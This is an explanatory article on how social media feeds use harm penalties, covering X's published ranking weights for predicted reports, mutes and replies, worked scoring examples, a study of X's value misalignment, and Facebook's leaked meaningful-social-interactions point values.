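# Harm penalties in recommendation algorithms: how they work and what side effects they have

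## How a feed scores posts and where a harm penalty enters

A social media feed is the list of posts that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. On most large platforms, a set of programs called a recommender system picks a few dozen posts from a very large stock and sorts them by ranking score, a number it computes separately for each pair of post and viewer. The score consists mostly of predictions about what the viewer will do, for example whether they will like, reply to or share the post.

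A harm penalty is any term or multiplier that lowers a post's ranking score because the system predicts harm. The system may predict how likely the viewer is to report the post or mute its author, or it may use a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a post belongs to a category such as harassment. The penalty usually demotes the post, which stays on the platform but reaches fewer people or appears lower in their feeds. These predictions rely on measurable proxies that the platform hopes will track harm, but they can be high for harmless posts and low for harmful ones.

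### One feed request

X, formerly Twitter, publishes part of its ranking code. According to the documentation released with the May version (X, 2026), when a user opens the "For You" feed, the system looks up their recent activity and the accounts they follow. It gathers candidate posts from those accounts and adds posts from other accounts that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply, repost or take other actions, and the system combines these estimates into a score. It then makes some final adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The system sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, and filters out deleted posts, spam, violence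 and gore.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one reader's AI-assisted review of the code as it stood in August 2026, estimates that the feed starts with a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. It keeps the extra 15 because the visibility check runs after ranking and will remove some posts.

Other platforms follow much the same sequence. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) drew on company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents for *How Platform Recommenders Work*, and found a common pattern of moderation, candidate generation, ranking and reranking (a final reordering, mostly to improve the mix). The checks do not always happen at the same stage. Meta says Facebook's system excludes posts flagged for breaking the company's rules when it gathers its inventory, which is the first step.

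### The formula

In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score(u, p) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, p)

Here u is the viewer, p is the post, and a is an action that the platform predicts, such as a like, a reply or a report. P(a | u, p) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the viewer will take action a if shown the post. A machine-learning model estimates it from past behaviour. The weight wₐ sets how much action a counts. Σₐ means that the system adds up the products for all the actions.

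Weights can be negative. X gives negative weights to negative signals, which are signs that a post was unwanted, such as a report, mute, block or click on "not interested". As an invented example, suppose a like has weight 1, a reply 10 and a report −500. Post A has a 10% chance of a like from this viewer, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so its score is 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.15. Post B has chances of 12%, 1% and 0.002%, so its score is 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.21, and it ranks first. Without the report term, A would rank first, with 0.40 to B's 0.22.

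The −500 weight is so large mostly because reports have a low base rate, meaning they occur in a very small share of all views. The predicted probabilities are therefore tiny, and only a large weight lets them change the score noticeably. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A large weight also magnifies prediction errors. If the model put the chance of a report on post A at 0.1% instead of 0.05%, A's score would fall from 0.15 to −0.10.

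Engineers set some of the weights by hand, and on some platforms an algorithm searches for the values that best serve an overriding goal such as retention (keeping users coming back). Cunningham and colleagues wrote up a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, who had no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise retention. Production formulas also often add hundreds of terms and context-dependent changes to the simple sum. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, in which engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and train a neural network on those values to produce the score directly. The value of a report or a like is then set in the training data instead of in the formula's weights.

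### Why removal does not settle the matter

If a platform only deleted posts that break its rules and ranked the rest by engagement, some harmful posts would circulate before moderators acted. Users can report a post only after somebody has seen it, and human reviewers cannot look at everything. LinkedIn, for example, uses reports to decide which items its reviewers see first. A ranking score can respond sooner than deletion and on weaker evidence. Meta's list of ranking signals for Facebook includes whether a post likely contains nudity, graphic violence or another violation. It also includes how many confirmed violations the account has accrued, so past moderation decisions affect the ranking of an account's later posts.

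The other difficulty is that much unwanted material breaks no rule. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement the closer they come to what Facebook prohibits, wherever the company draws the line, even when people say afterwards that they didn't like the posts. He called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues dispute that description because recommenders influence which posts people see and what creators find worthwhile to make. Whether or not the pattern is natural, a score based only on engagement will tend to rank such posts higher, and a rule against them would only move the line.

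### Filter, multiplier, weight, guardrail

A feed can account for harm at four points in this process. The bluntest option is a filter, which drops a post regardless of its score. This suits material that a platform never wants to recommend. But the filter relies on a classifier that gives a probability, and somebody has to choose a cut-off, so a post just above it is removed while a post just below it loses nothing. X reduces this problem by applying stricter rules to accounts the viewer doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X skips when the viewer follows the author. A filter tuned to catch as much spam as possible also catches innocent posts, and that mistake is worse when the viewer has asked to hear from the account.

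A multiplier instead shrinks the score, for example by half. The post can still appear if little else competes with it. The effect depends on how large the score was originally. Nieman Lab (2021), relaying press reports on leaked Facebook documents, described a demotion that halved a post's score and pushed most such posts far down the feed. A few posts, however, had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. Multipliers can also raise posts with negative scores, since halving −10 gives −5. X's code happens to prevent this because, before the later multipliers apply, it squeezes the score of any post whose negative predictions outweigh the positive ones into a narrow band just above zero.

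Even when a multiplier lowers a post's score as intended, it is hard to predict how much audience the post will lose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, simulates a post that spreads as users reshare it. Cutting the chance that a user sees the post by 10% hardly changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced the reach tenfold because the post no longer escaped its author's immediate network. Narayanan attaches no importance to the exact figures. His point, which applies to any method of demotion, is that small demotions can have drastic effects and that nobody can easily predict which ones will.

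With a negative weight, harm and engagement compete in the same sum. A slight risk costs the post a little and a serious risk costs it a lot, which neither a filter nor a fixed multiplier can manage. The reverse side is that a sufficiently engaging post can outbid its penalty. The weight may apply to a predicted action, as in the example above, or to a judgement about the post. Thorburn and colleagues call judgements of this kind "integrity signals" and give as examples the probability that an item is low-quality news or comes from an ad farm, a site that exists to carry advertising. Written out, the score becomes

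score(u, p) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, p) − Σⱼ vⱼ × Q(j | p)

where Q(j | p) is a classifier's estimate that post p belongs to the unwanted category j, and vⱼ is the size of the penalty for that category.

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse if a change to the ranking is to launch. Engineers give the new weights to a random group of users, leave everyone else on the old ones and compare the two groups. If the new weights lead to more views of rule-breaking posts, or to more people saying in a survey that they were harassed, the team can hold the change back. This can catch effects that nobody wrote into the formula. But a guardrail metric doesn't act on individual posts, so it cannot protect a particular person from a particular post, and its usefulness depends heavily on how long the test runs. Launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and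 colleagues, whereas comparisons with a group that keeps the old version run for six to twelve months. In a Facebook test they cite, a random group of users had fewer quality terms in their ranking formula, and the terms against clickbait and ad farms made the largest difference. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, so a team that looked only at that month would have concluded that the penalties were reducing engagement. After two years these users were less active than others.

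### One viewer or every viewer, predicted or counted

In the longer formula, P(a | u, p) is a prediction about one viewer and varies from person to person, while Q(j | p) is a judgement about the post and is the same for everybody. For example, if a post ridicules a pupil at a school, classmates who find it funny are unlikely to report it, so a penalty on predicted reports will barely lower it in their feeds, however much it hurts the pupil. A harassment classifier would lower it for all of them if it flagged the post, but it may well miss it. Cunningham and colleagues note that such classifiers often fail to capture the experience of harassment, partly through error, partly because platforms and users define the word differently, and partly because the harm can depend on the relationship between the people involved, which the text does not reveal. Facebook uses both kinds of estimate. Meta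 says that the predicted chance that a viewer will hide or report a post reduces its distribution, and that its systems separately predict whether the content is problematic.

The weight on a report multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will report the post. Reports the post has actually received, however many, subtract nothing directly from its score. When X's weights became public, people divided the weight on a report by the weight on a like and announced that one report cancels 468 likes, but, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the formula doesn't offset actual likes with actual reports.

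Organised reporting may still do harm. Reports may become training data for the model that makes the predictions, and they can trigger a moderator's review. A 2019 study of Twitter, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found users reporting posts and accounts to benefit themselves or a cause. In response, some platforms cap how much such signals can count, or give each user a trust score that helps decide whether a report leads to immediate demotion or to human review.

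### Clickbait and the trouble with proxies

Reports, clicks and classifier outputs are all proxies, measurable quantities that a platform uses in place of the thing it cares about. A platform has little choice but to use them. A company may want users to be content and still using its service next year, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, no measurement connects the choice of one post at one moment to that goal, while engagement can be measured for every post. Relying on proxies is risky because a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target, a principle known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

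Clickbait is the textbook case of a signal becoming less reliable once a feed ranks by it. Early recommenders often ranked items by how likely the user was to click on them. A click is decent evidence of interest as long as headlines describe their articles accurately. But under this ranking, exaggerated headlines did better than honest ones, which gave publishers a strong reason to write more of them. Click rates stayed high but became weaker evidence of interest. YouTube ranked by clicks until 2012, and misleading thumbnails became ubiquitous there.

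Platforms first responded to clickbait with measures that were harder to game. After YouTube introduced watch time, clicks dropped at first, but more users came back in the longer run. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe in *What are you optimizing for?* how Yahoo and Facebook adopted dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the feed, and how Facebook also compared clicks with shares. These hand-made measures proved too crude even for a concept as simple as clickbait. Facebook, Flipboard and others then trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Stray and colleagues judge these classifiers more effective because they draw on more human feedback and a more flexible model.

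But every replacement was also a proxy. Stray and colleagues warn that switching from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure. A clickbait classifier can learn only what its labellers recognised as clickbait. Harm penalties have the same problem. Predicted reports fall when people see less abuse, but they also fall when the report button becomes harder to find or when abusive posts mainly reach people who never report anything.

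## X: negative weights on predicted reports, mutes and blocks

Most platforms keep the size of their harm penalties secret. X is a partial exception, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes it as the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code. Outsiders can therefore use real weights in the ranking formula to calculate how much a predicted report lowers a post's score on X and how much a predicted reply raises it.

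### What X has published

In March 2023, Twitter, as X was then called, published much of its ranking code online, along with the weights. The configuration multiplied the predicted probability of a report by −369 and that of other negative feedback by −74, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the tweet's author then responded to had a weight of 75, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the 2023 code, gives the example of a tweet with a 20% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a reply that the author responds to. Together these add 1.525 to the score, while a 2% chance of negative feedback subtracts 1.48.

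The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes the high weight on negative feedback as a good thing, because it let people improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. The essay also says that platforms change their weights often, so the published list would stay useful only if Twitter kept it current. The public figures soon became outdated, though accounts differ on whether Twitter ever updated the release. Social Media Today wrote in January 2026 that the company had never updated the code, whereas the Knight essay records one change to the weights file soon after the release.

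X published new code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Researchers told Engadget that the January code was of little use for understanding how X worked in 2026. In its documentation for the May release, X said that blocks, mutes and reports had negative weights but didn't give the numbers, so some writers used old ones. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* mentioned a ratio of 13.5, which matches the reply weight from 2023, but said it was unclear whether the figure still applied.

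X published its weights again on 13 August, when it added a configuration file with its working weights and the code that filters posts, according to Antipov's report for a Russian security news site, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026). The fullest list is in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a reading of the file by the marketing agency Foreground Digital. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) agree with it on every weight they list. The December figures have weaker support because they come from a single X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

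| Predicted action | March 2023 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 (one user's account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (negative feedback in general) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Copy the link | – | 20 | 20 |

A dash means that these accounts give no separate figure.

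The feed only sorts posts by their scores, so doubling every weight would leave the order unchanged, and only the relative sizes of the weights matter. The weight on a report has fallen relative to the weight on a like, from 738 times as large in 2023 to 468 times in August 2026 and about 331 times in December. It rose relative to the weight on a reply, from 27 times as large in 2023 to 47 times in August 2026, because X cut the reply weight by more than half. For harmful posts, the comparison with replies matters more, since people who are angry at a post tend to reply to it. Both comparisons are rough because X has replaced the model that makes the predictions since 2023, and the new one may give the same post quite different probabilities.

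### Why a rare action gets a large weight

According to a comment above the list of weights in the August code, each weight reflects both how much X values the action and how often people take it. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. At the published weights of 0.5 for a like and 20 for a copied link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the copied link adds 0.02. If both had a weight of 0.5, the copied link would add only 0.0005 and would almost never change the order of two posts. The 40-fold difference in weight therefore mostly makes up for the 50-fold difference in frequency.

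People outside X therefore can't infer the company's priorities from the list of weights. A mute counts for almost twice as much as a block, although blocking someone is more drastic. X may regard a mute as better evidence that a post was unwanted, since people also block accounts for reasons unrelated to the post. Or the weight may be larger because mutes are rarer. The published lists don't include base rates, so outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart.

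The weights apply to predictions of what a user will do, but many readers thought they applied to counts of actual reports and likes. On the day of the August release, Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told his followers that "One report can destroy your entire post." The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, makes the same mistake. The Space Lab relays X's own correction and adds that, because the predictions are made separately for each user, one user's dislike doesn't automatically push a post down for everyone else.

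The ratio of 468 applies to predicted probabilities. If the predicted chance of a report rises from 0.02% to 0.03%, the score falls by 0.0234. To make up for that, the predicted chance of a like would have to rise by 4.68 percentage points, for example from 5% to 9.68%. It is easy to mistake the ratio for a number of likes per report. Foreground Digital explains at length that the system predicts actions and doesn't count them, but a few paragraphs later it says that one report outweighs a large number of likes.

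Organised reporting can still hurt a post in the indirect ways described earlier, but X has not published a fixed penalty for each report.

### When the total falls below zero

With penalties this large, many posts will have a negative total for some viewers. X rescales these totals into the band just above zero mentioned earlier, so the posts rank below every post with a non-negative total but aren't removed at this point. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the posts keep their order within the band, so one with a total of −0.09 still ranks above one with −2.

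X then multiplies the scores several more times, and because of the band, these multipliers lower a bad post's score instead of raising it. A post from an account the viewer doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%.

The band also limits the effect of a penalty. A post in it is unlikely to appear, because a few thousand candidates compete for 50 places and those above the band are normally chosen first. A much higher risk of a report then makes little further difference to how many people see the post. The weights mainly affect posts near the border, where a small change in one prediction decides whether a post competes normally or drops to the bottom.

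### A calm post and an enraging one

The August weights can be used to check whether the penalties are large enough to hold back a post that makes people angry. This example compares two posts with the same predictions for one viewer, except that the enraging post is three times as likely to get a reply and twice as likely to get a report. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out the many predictions that are the same for both posts.

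| Predicted action | Weight | Calm post: chance | Calm post: adds | Enraging post: chance | Enraging post: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.0250 | 5% | 0.0250 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 3% | 0.1500 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.1% | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.0468 | 0.04% | −0.0936 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0050** | | **0.0582** |

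The enraging post ranks higher because its extra replies add 0.10 to its score and its extra reports subtract only 0.0468. It would fall behind the calm post if its report probability rose above about 0.063%, more than three times that of the calm post. In general, provoking people raises a post's score as long as it adds more than 47 expected replies for each expected report. The threshold was 27 under the 2023 weights, so X now rewards provocation less, but a post that starts an argument can easily draw a hundred replies for each report.

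The calm post's total is only just above zero. If the model put its chance of a report at 0.03% instead of 0.02%, the total would be about −0.018 and the post would drop into the band at the bottom. An error of one in ten thousand is hard to avoid when reports are so rare. The enraging post would keep its lead after the same error, because its replies add enough to its total to offset it.

Viewing time may widen the gap. In 2023 Twitter apparently did not use how long people paused on a tweet, and the Knight essay supported this choice because people can't help staring at trashy content they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. If a quarrel holds the viewer ten seconds longer than the calm post does, it gains 0.04, which nearly offsets the penalty for its additional risk of a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that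 the model may rescale its estimates of viewing time, so the real contribution could be smaller. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that X had added models that predict viewing time and whether someone will read a post to the end, but had not disclosed how much influence they have.

The example depends on the viewer replying to a post that angers them without muting, blocking or reporting its author. If the same viewer were also three times as likely to click "not interested", the enraging post would score −0.028 and lose. The open questions are therefore how people behave when they see something they object to, and whether the algorithm wrongly treats that behavior as a sign that they want more of it.

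### Replies and the values people hold

The best public evidence on this comes from *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026). In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active X users in the United States, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their "For You" feed, which X ranks, and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they have chosen. They also reported their own values using a standard psychological theory that distinguishes 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and rule conformity. A language model that the researchers had trained on human judgements then estimated which of these values each post expressed.

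The researchers compared each participant's ranking of the values with two other rankings. One ranked the values by how often they appeared in posts from followed accounts. The other ranked them by how strongly they were associated with X promoting a followed account's post into the "For You" feed. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

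Posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.302 with participants' own values, so people generally followed accounts that shared their outlook. The values that X amplified had a correlation of −0.150, so the ranking tended to pick posts that matched users' values less. X promoted posts expressing tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and held back posts expressing care for others or concern for nature. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the correlation was similar for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037).

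To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after installing the extension. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but in the 2023 code a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The researchers suggest that Democrats in particular argue with posts they reject, and that the algorithm treats these replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts.

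This account fits the calculation for the calm and the enraging post, but some parts of it have stronger evidence than others. The two main correlations draw on the feeds of several hundred people and have narrow margins of error. The finding about replies draws on far less data, since the personal engagement data contain only 961 interactions by 149 participants. If the 6.8% refers to that set, about 65 of those interactions were replies. The correlations for replies are also close to zero, which suggests that people reply to a mixture of posts they agree and disagree with. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein says the party difference might also arise because X carries more right-wing content overall.

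The study is also limited as evidence about harm penalties, because it didn't record reports, mutes or blocks, and a post isn't harmful just because it expresses values the reader doesn't share. A Democrat who sees a post praising tradition, for example, hasn't suffered anything a harm penalty should prevent. The results do suggest that replies are a poor measure of whether people want a post. This agrees with an earlier audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025), in which users said they were less keen on the political tweets that engagement ranking had selected. If a platform gives replies a large positive weight, its penalties have to offset the resulting error before they can reduce harm.

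### The bonus for friends' posts

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded on X in August 2026 and agreed with the diagnosis. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, and that X had known angry replies were bringing users more of it. He added that this was no longer true. According to Bier, X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" on friends' posts the month before, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

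The first half of this statement is stronger evidence than the second, because Bier had access to X's internal measurements and was conceding a fault in a system he had helped to run. When he claimed the fault had been fixed, he gave no data, did not define ragebait and did not describe the test. No independent check of the claim seems to have appeared. The *PNAS* study can't provide one, because its data predate the change by almost two years.

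The change in the published code is also smaller than the one Bier announced. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is neither a reply nor a repost. This raises the weight to 20, which is four times the normal value rather than fifteen times. The bonus applies only to the reply term, so a friend's post gains little if the viewer's predicted chance of replying is low.

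This would plausibly reduce ragebait from strangers. Suppose the calm post in the example comes from a friend and the enraging one from a stranger. The friend's post now scores 0.155, while the stranger's keeps 75% of its 0.058, so it drops to about 0.044 and falls behind. If most ragebait on X comes from accounts that people have no mutual tie with, this kind of change could remove a good deal of it from the top of the feed.

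When both posts come from friends, however, the bonus favors the enraging one. A calm post from one friend scores 0.155 and an enraging post from another scores 0.508, because replies count four times as much while the penalty for reports is unchanged. An enraging post from a friend needs only about 12 additional replies for each additional report to come out ahead, compared with 47 for other accounts. A good deal of bullying also takes place in quarrels among people who know each other. It is unknown whether the bonus has made these quarrels more prominent, and a measure of ragebait might miss the effect, because a cruel joke about a classmate doesn't look like political provocation. People with few mutual contacts would get little from the change.

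In the August code, a reply from anyone still counted ten times as much as a like and five times as much as a repost, so Bier's remark that X no longer favours replies also needs qualifying.

### Changes after August

According to the user who tracks the releases, X changed the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two increases are exactly 10% each and the last is 5%, which suggests that X was raising the penalty in small steps and watching the effect. The weights on reports, mutes and blocks stayed the same.

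Over the whole period the penalty for "not interested" grew by 29%, but the weight on a like grew by 42%, from 0.5 to 0.708. A predicted "not interested" therefore offset 86 predicted likes in August and only 79 in December. The penalty did grow relative to the weight on a copied link, which didn't change. The enraging post in the example keeps the same lead if the reply weight is still 5, because the two posts have the same chance of a like and of a "not interested" click.

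A second change in the autumn affects replies. According to the same user, X added labels on 19 November for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but didn't switch them on at first. Grok, the AI model developed by Musk's company xAI, assigns the labels as part of a spam check, whatever the size of the account. X says the ranking no longer counts predicted replies for a post with the reply label. Since the early December release, the system has looked up these labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed. The public code omits one last switch. The user thinks it is probably on, since looking up 200 labels for every feed would otherwise be pointless, but couldn't confirm it.

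If the label works as X describes, it could have a much larger effect than any of the adjustments to the weights. Without its replies, the enraging post in the example would drop from 0.058 to −0.092 under the August weights, and then be moved into the band just above zero. It would then rank below the calm post, even with the same weight on reports.

That would happen only if Grok labelled the post. "Comment YES if you agree" is easy to recognise as bait because it explicitly asks for replies. A post that insults a group of people may draw just as many without asking. The label resembles the clickbait classifiers that Facebook and others adopted once clicks had become unreliable. It corrects a proxy by using a model to recognise the most obvious attempts to exploit it. This gives authors who depend on replies a reason to provoke them in less obvious ways.

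The December code also contained another measure, which was switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had received more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, or far more clicks on its link than usual. X calls this signal "negativity". Unlike the weights, it would respond to what people had already done, so the cut would be the same for everyone who didn't follow the author. The reason for it seems to be that people often repost things that outrage them without liking them. But they also repost warnings, appeals for help and news of a death without liking them, and the ratio of reposts to likes can't distinguish these from posts that cause outrage.

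### Labels users can see and predictions they can't

The weights apply only to posts that X is willing to recommend. A separate system attaches labels to posts and accounts, and some labels keep a post out of certain feeds regardless of its score. According to the user who tracks the releases, a post labelled as an insult aimed at a person never reaches the "For You" feed of anyone who doesn't follow its author. This protects the target from a large hostile audience of strangers, but not from the author's followers, who in a case of school bullying may be the whole class.

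Together with the August code, X introduced a page called "Under the Hood", which shows users which labels on their account and recent posts might limit their reach. Social Media Today quotes a statement in which X says it wants people "to be able to answer for themselves" whether a platform is holding them back. The tool began as a pilot. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X chose participants at random from accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the previous month. The page serves people who fear that X has demoted them unfairly, but targets of abusive posts can't use it to find out whether X labelled those posts.

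X did not publish the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules because, it says, bad actors could use the information to get around the rules or produce spam. The concern is reasonable, since a spammer with a copy of the classifier could reword a message until it passed. An anonymous inventory of the release, *What's missing* (2026), lists other gaps, including the prompts given to the content-checking system, some of the rule files and several severity cut-offs, which X had replaced with the placeholder 9.99.

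X has a stronger case for keeping its exact cut-offs secret than for hiding how well its predictions work. It could publish how often its classifiers flag harmless posts, or how many posts they miss that users later report as abusive, without helping spammers evade them. X did let outside specialists in recommender systems review the August code before its release, but the code around a classifier doesn't reveal the classifier's error rate.

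The ranking model is also only partly public. In May X released a small trained version of Phoenix, the model that estimates the probabilities, so that outsiders could run the whole process on their own computers. *What's missing* lists the live model's trained parameters among the things X withheld. Outsiders can look up the −234 weight on a predicted report, but they can't test which posts the live model predicts people will report, or whether it underestimates reports on abuse that victims tend not to speak up about.

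## Facebook: comment weights, the angry reaction and "bad for the world" predictions

Facebook does not publish its weights. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to Congress in 2021. A group of 17 news organisations obtained redacted copies, and Gizmodo later put some of them online, with an index by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. The documents record why staff chose a weight and what they measured after changing it, which X's code mostly leaves out. But Haugen selected the documents, and they describe the feed of several years ago.

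### Thirty points for a comment

In late 2017 people on Facebook were liking, commenting and resharing less than they used to. The company responded with a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, which it announced in January 2018. The most detailed account of the metric is by Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an article for CNN that draws on the leaked documents. An internal note from December 2017 set these values for the first half of 2018:

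| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare was significant if it contained a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

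Other accounts give some different point values. The Wall Street Journal's list, quoted in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, puts a reply to an event at 30 points, and *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives a range of 15 to 30 for comments, depending on length. The accounts agree on the values for a like and a plain reshare. Facebook has confirmed that the metric existed and that it tested several versions, but the point values come from the leak.

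Facebook used MSI, a tally of past interactions, to judge how well the feed was doing. The ranking used predictions of those interactions. A significant comment was worth 30 likes, close to the 27 likes that a reply was worth in Twitter's 2023 code.

The test for significance was based on a comment's length, not its content. "You should be ashamed of yourself" has six different words and would earn the same 30 points as a six-word congratulation. Between strangers, either would earn 9 points. Ten such comments in a quarrel among strangers would therefore total 90 points, more than the 80 points a family photo would get from 80 friends' likes, if those likes count in full.

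### How Facebook arrived at the points

The team had a little over a month to choose the weights. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five large markets about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. The answers suggested that people cared more about who responded than how, which supported the multipliers for closeness. Many respondents also cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

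The team also analysed experiments in which some people received slightly more likes or comments than usual, to predict how many more posts those people would write. The points therefore partly measured how well each kind of feedback encouraged people to keep posting, which is a reasonable goal for a company whose users are posting less. But the points were a poor measure of whether readers benefited from the post that attracted the feedback, and they did not account for hostile comments, which may well make the recipient post less.

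Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told CNN that the research looked quite limited, since the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts, thought a change this large needed thousands of different tests. Facebook's spokeswoman said the company had run three tests before the launch, on a subset of users and with different strengths of the scale.

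Facebook publicly presented the change as good for its users. Mark Zuckerberg said it would favour posts by friends and family over those of businesses and media, partly because research suggested that content from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2021). Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, said Facebook had slightly overvalued the time people spent on it and undervalued their interactions with each other. The internal documents put more emphasis on the fall in engagement.

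By that standard MSI worked for a while. According to a research note from November 2019, it benefited most metrics during 2018, including daily users, revenue and time spent in the feed. But in April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September the company was using a mixture of MSI and more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of times people opened the app.

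### Publishers and political parties

In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that among posts linking to BuzzFeed, those with more negative comments got more clicks on the link. The same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites. In a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", the researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this at their audience's expense and compared the feed to a diet of fast food.

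The finding is a correlation, so the comments may not have caused the clicks. A report on a scandal, for example, may draw both clicks and angry comments because the scandal matters. But the memo's argument about incentives doesn't require the comments to cause the clicks. If posts that make people angry get more comments and more clicks, a publisher gains by writing more of them.

According to an internal Facebook note from April 2019, several European political parties told the company that the new ranking had changed politics for the worse. They said engagement with their positive posts and their policy posts had dropped, so they published far more negative material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning.

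These statements are somewhat credible because the parties were admitting something unflattering. But the parties also had a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices, and the Polish figure is an estimate by the people who wrote the posts. The note as reported contains no comparison with parties' conduct on other platforms or in countries where the change had less effect.

Outside evidence is consistent with this but doesn't establish the cause. In 2019 NewsWhip, a firm that tracks social media, found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had become more prominent since the change and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab noted that such content might have risen even without the algorithm's influence.

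Gizmodo reported that Haugen's lawyers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that Zuckerberg had misled investors by announcing a turn to meaningful interactions when, according to one of the documents, MSI had made misinformation and hate speech worse. The complaint presents only one side's reading of the documents.

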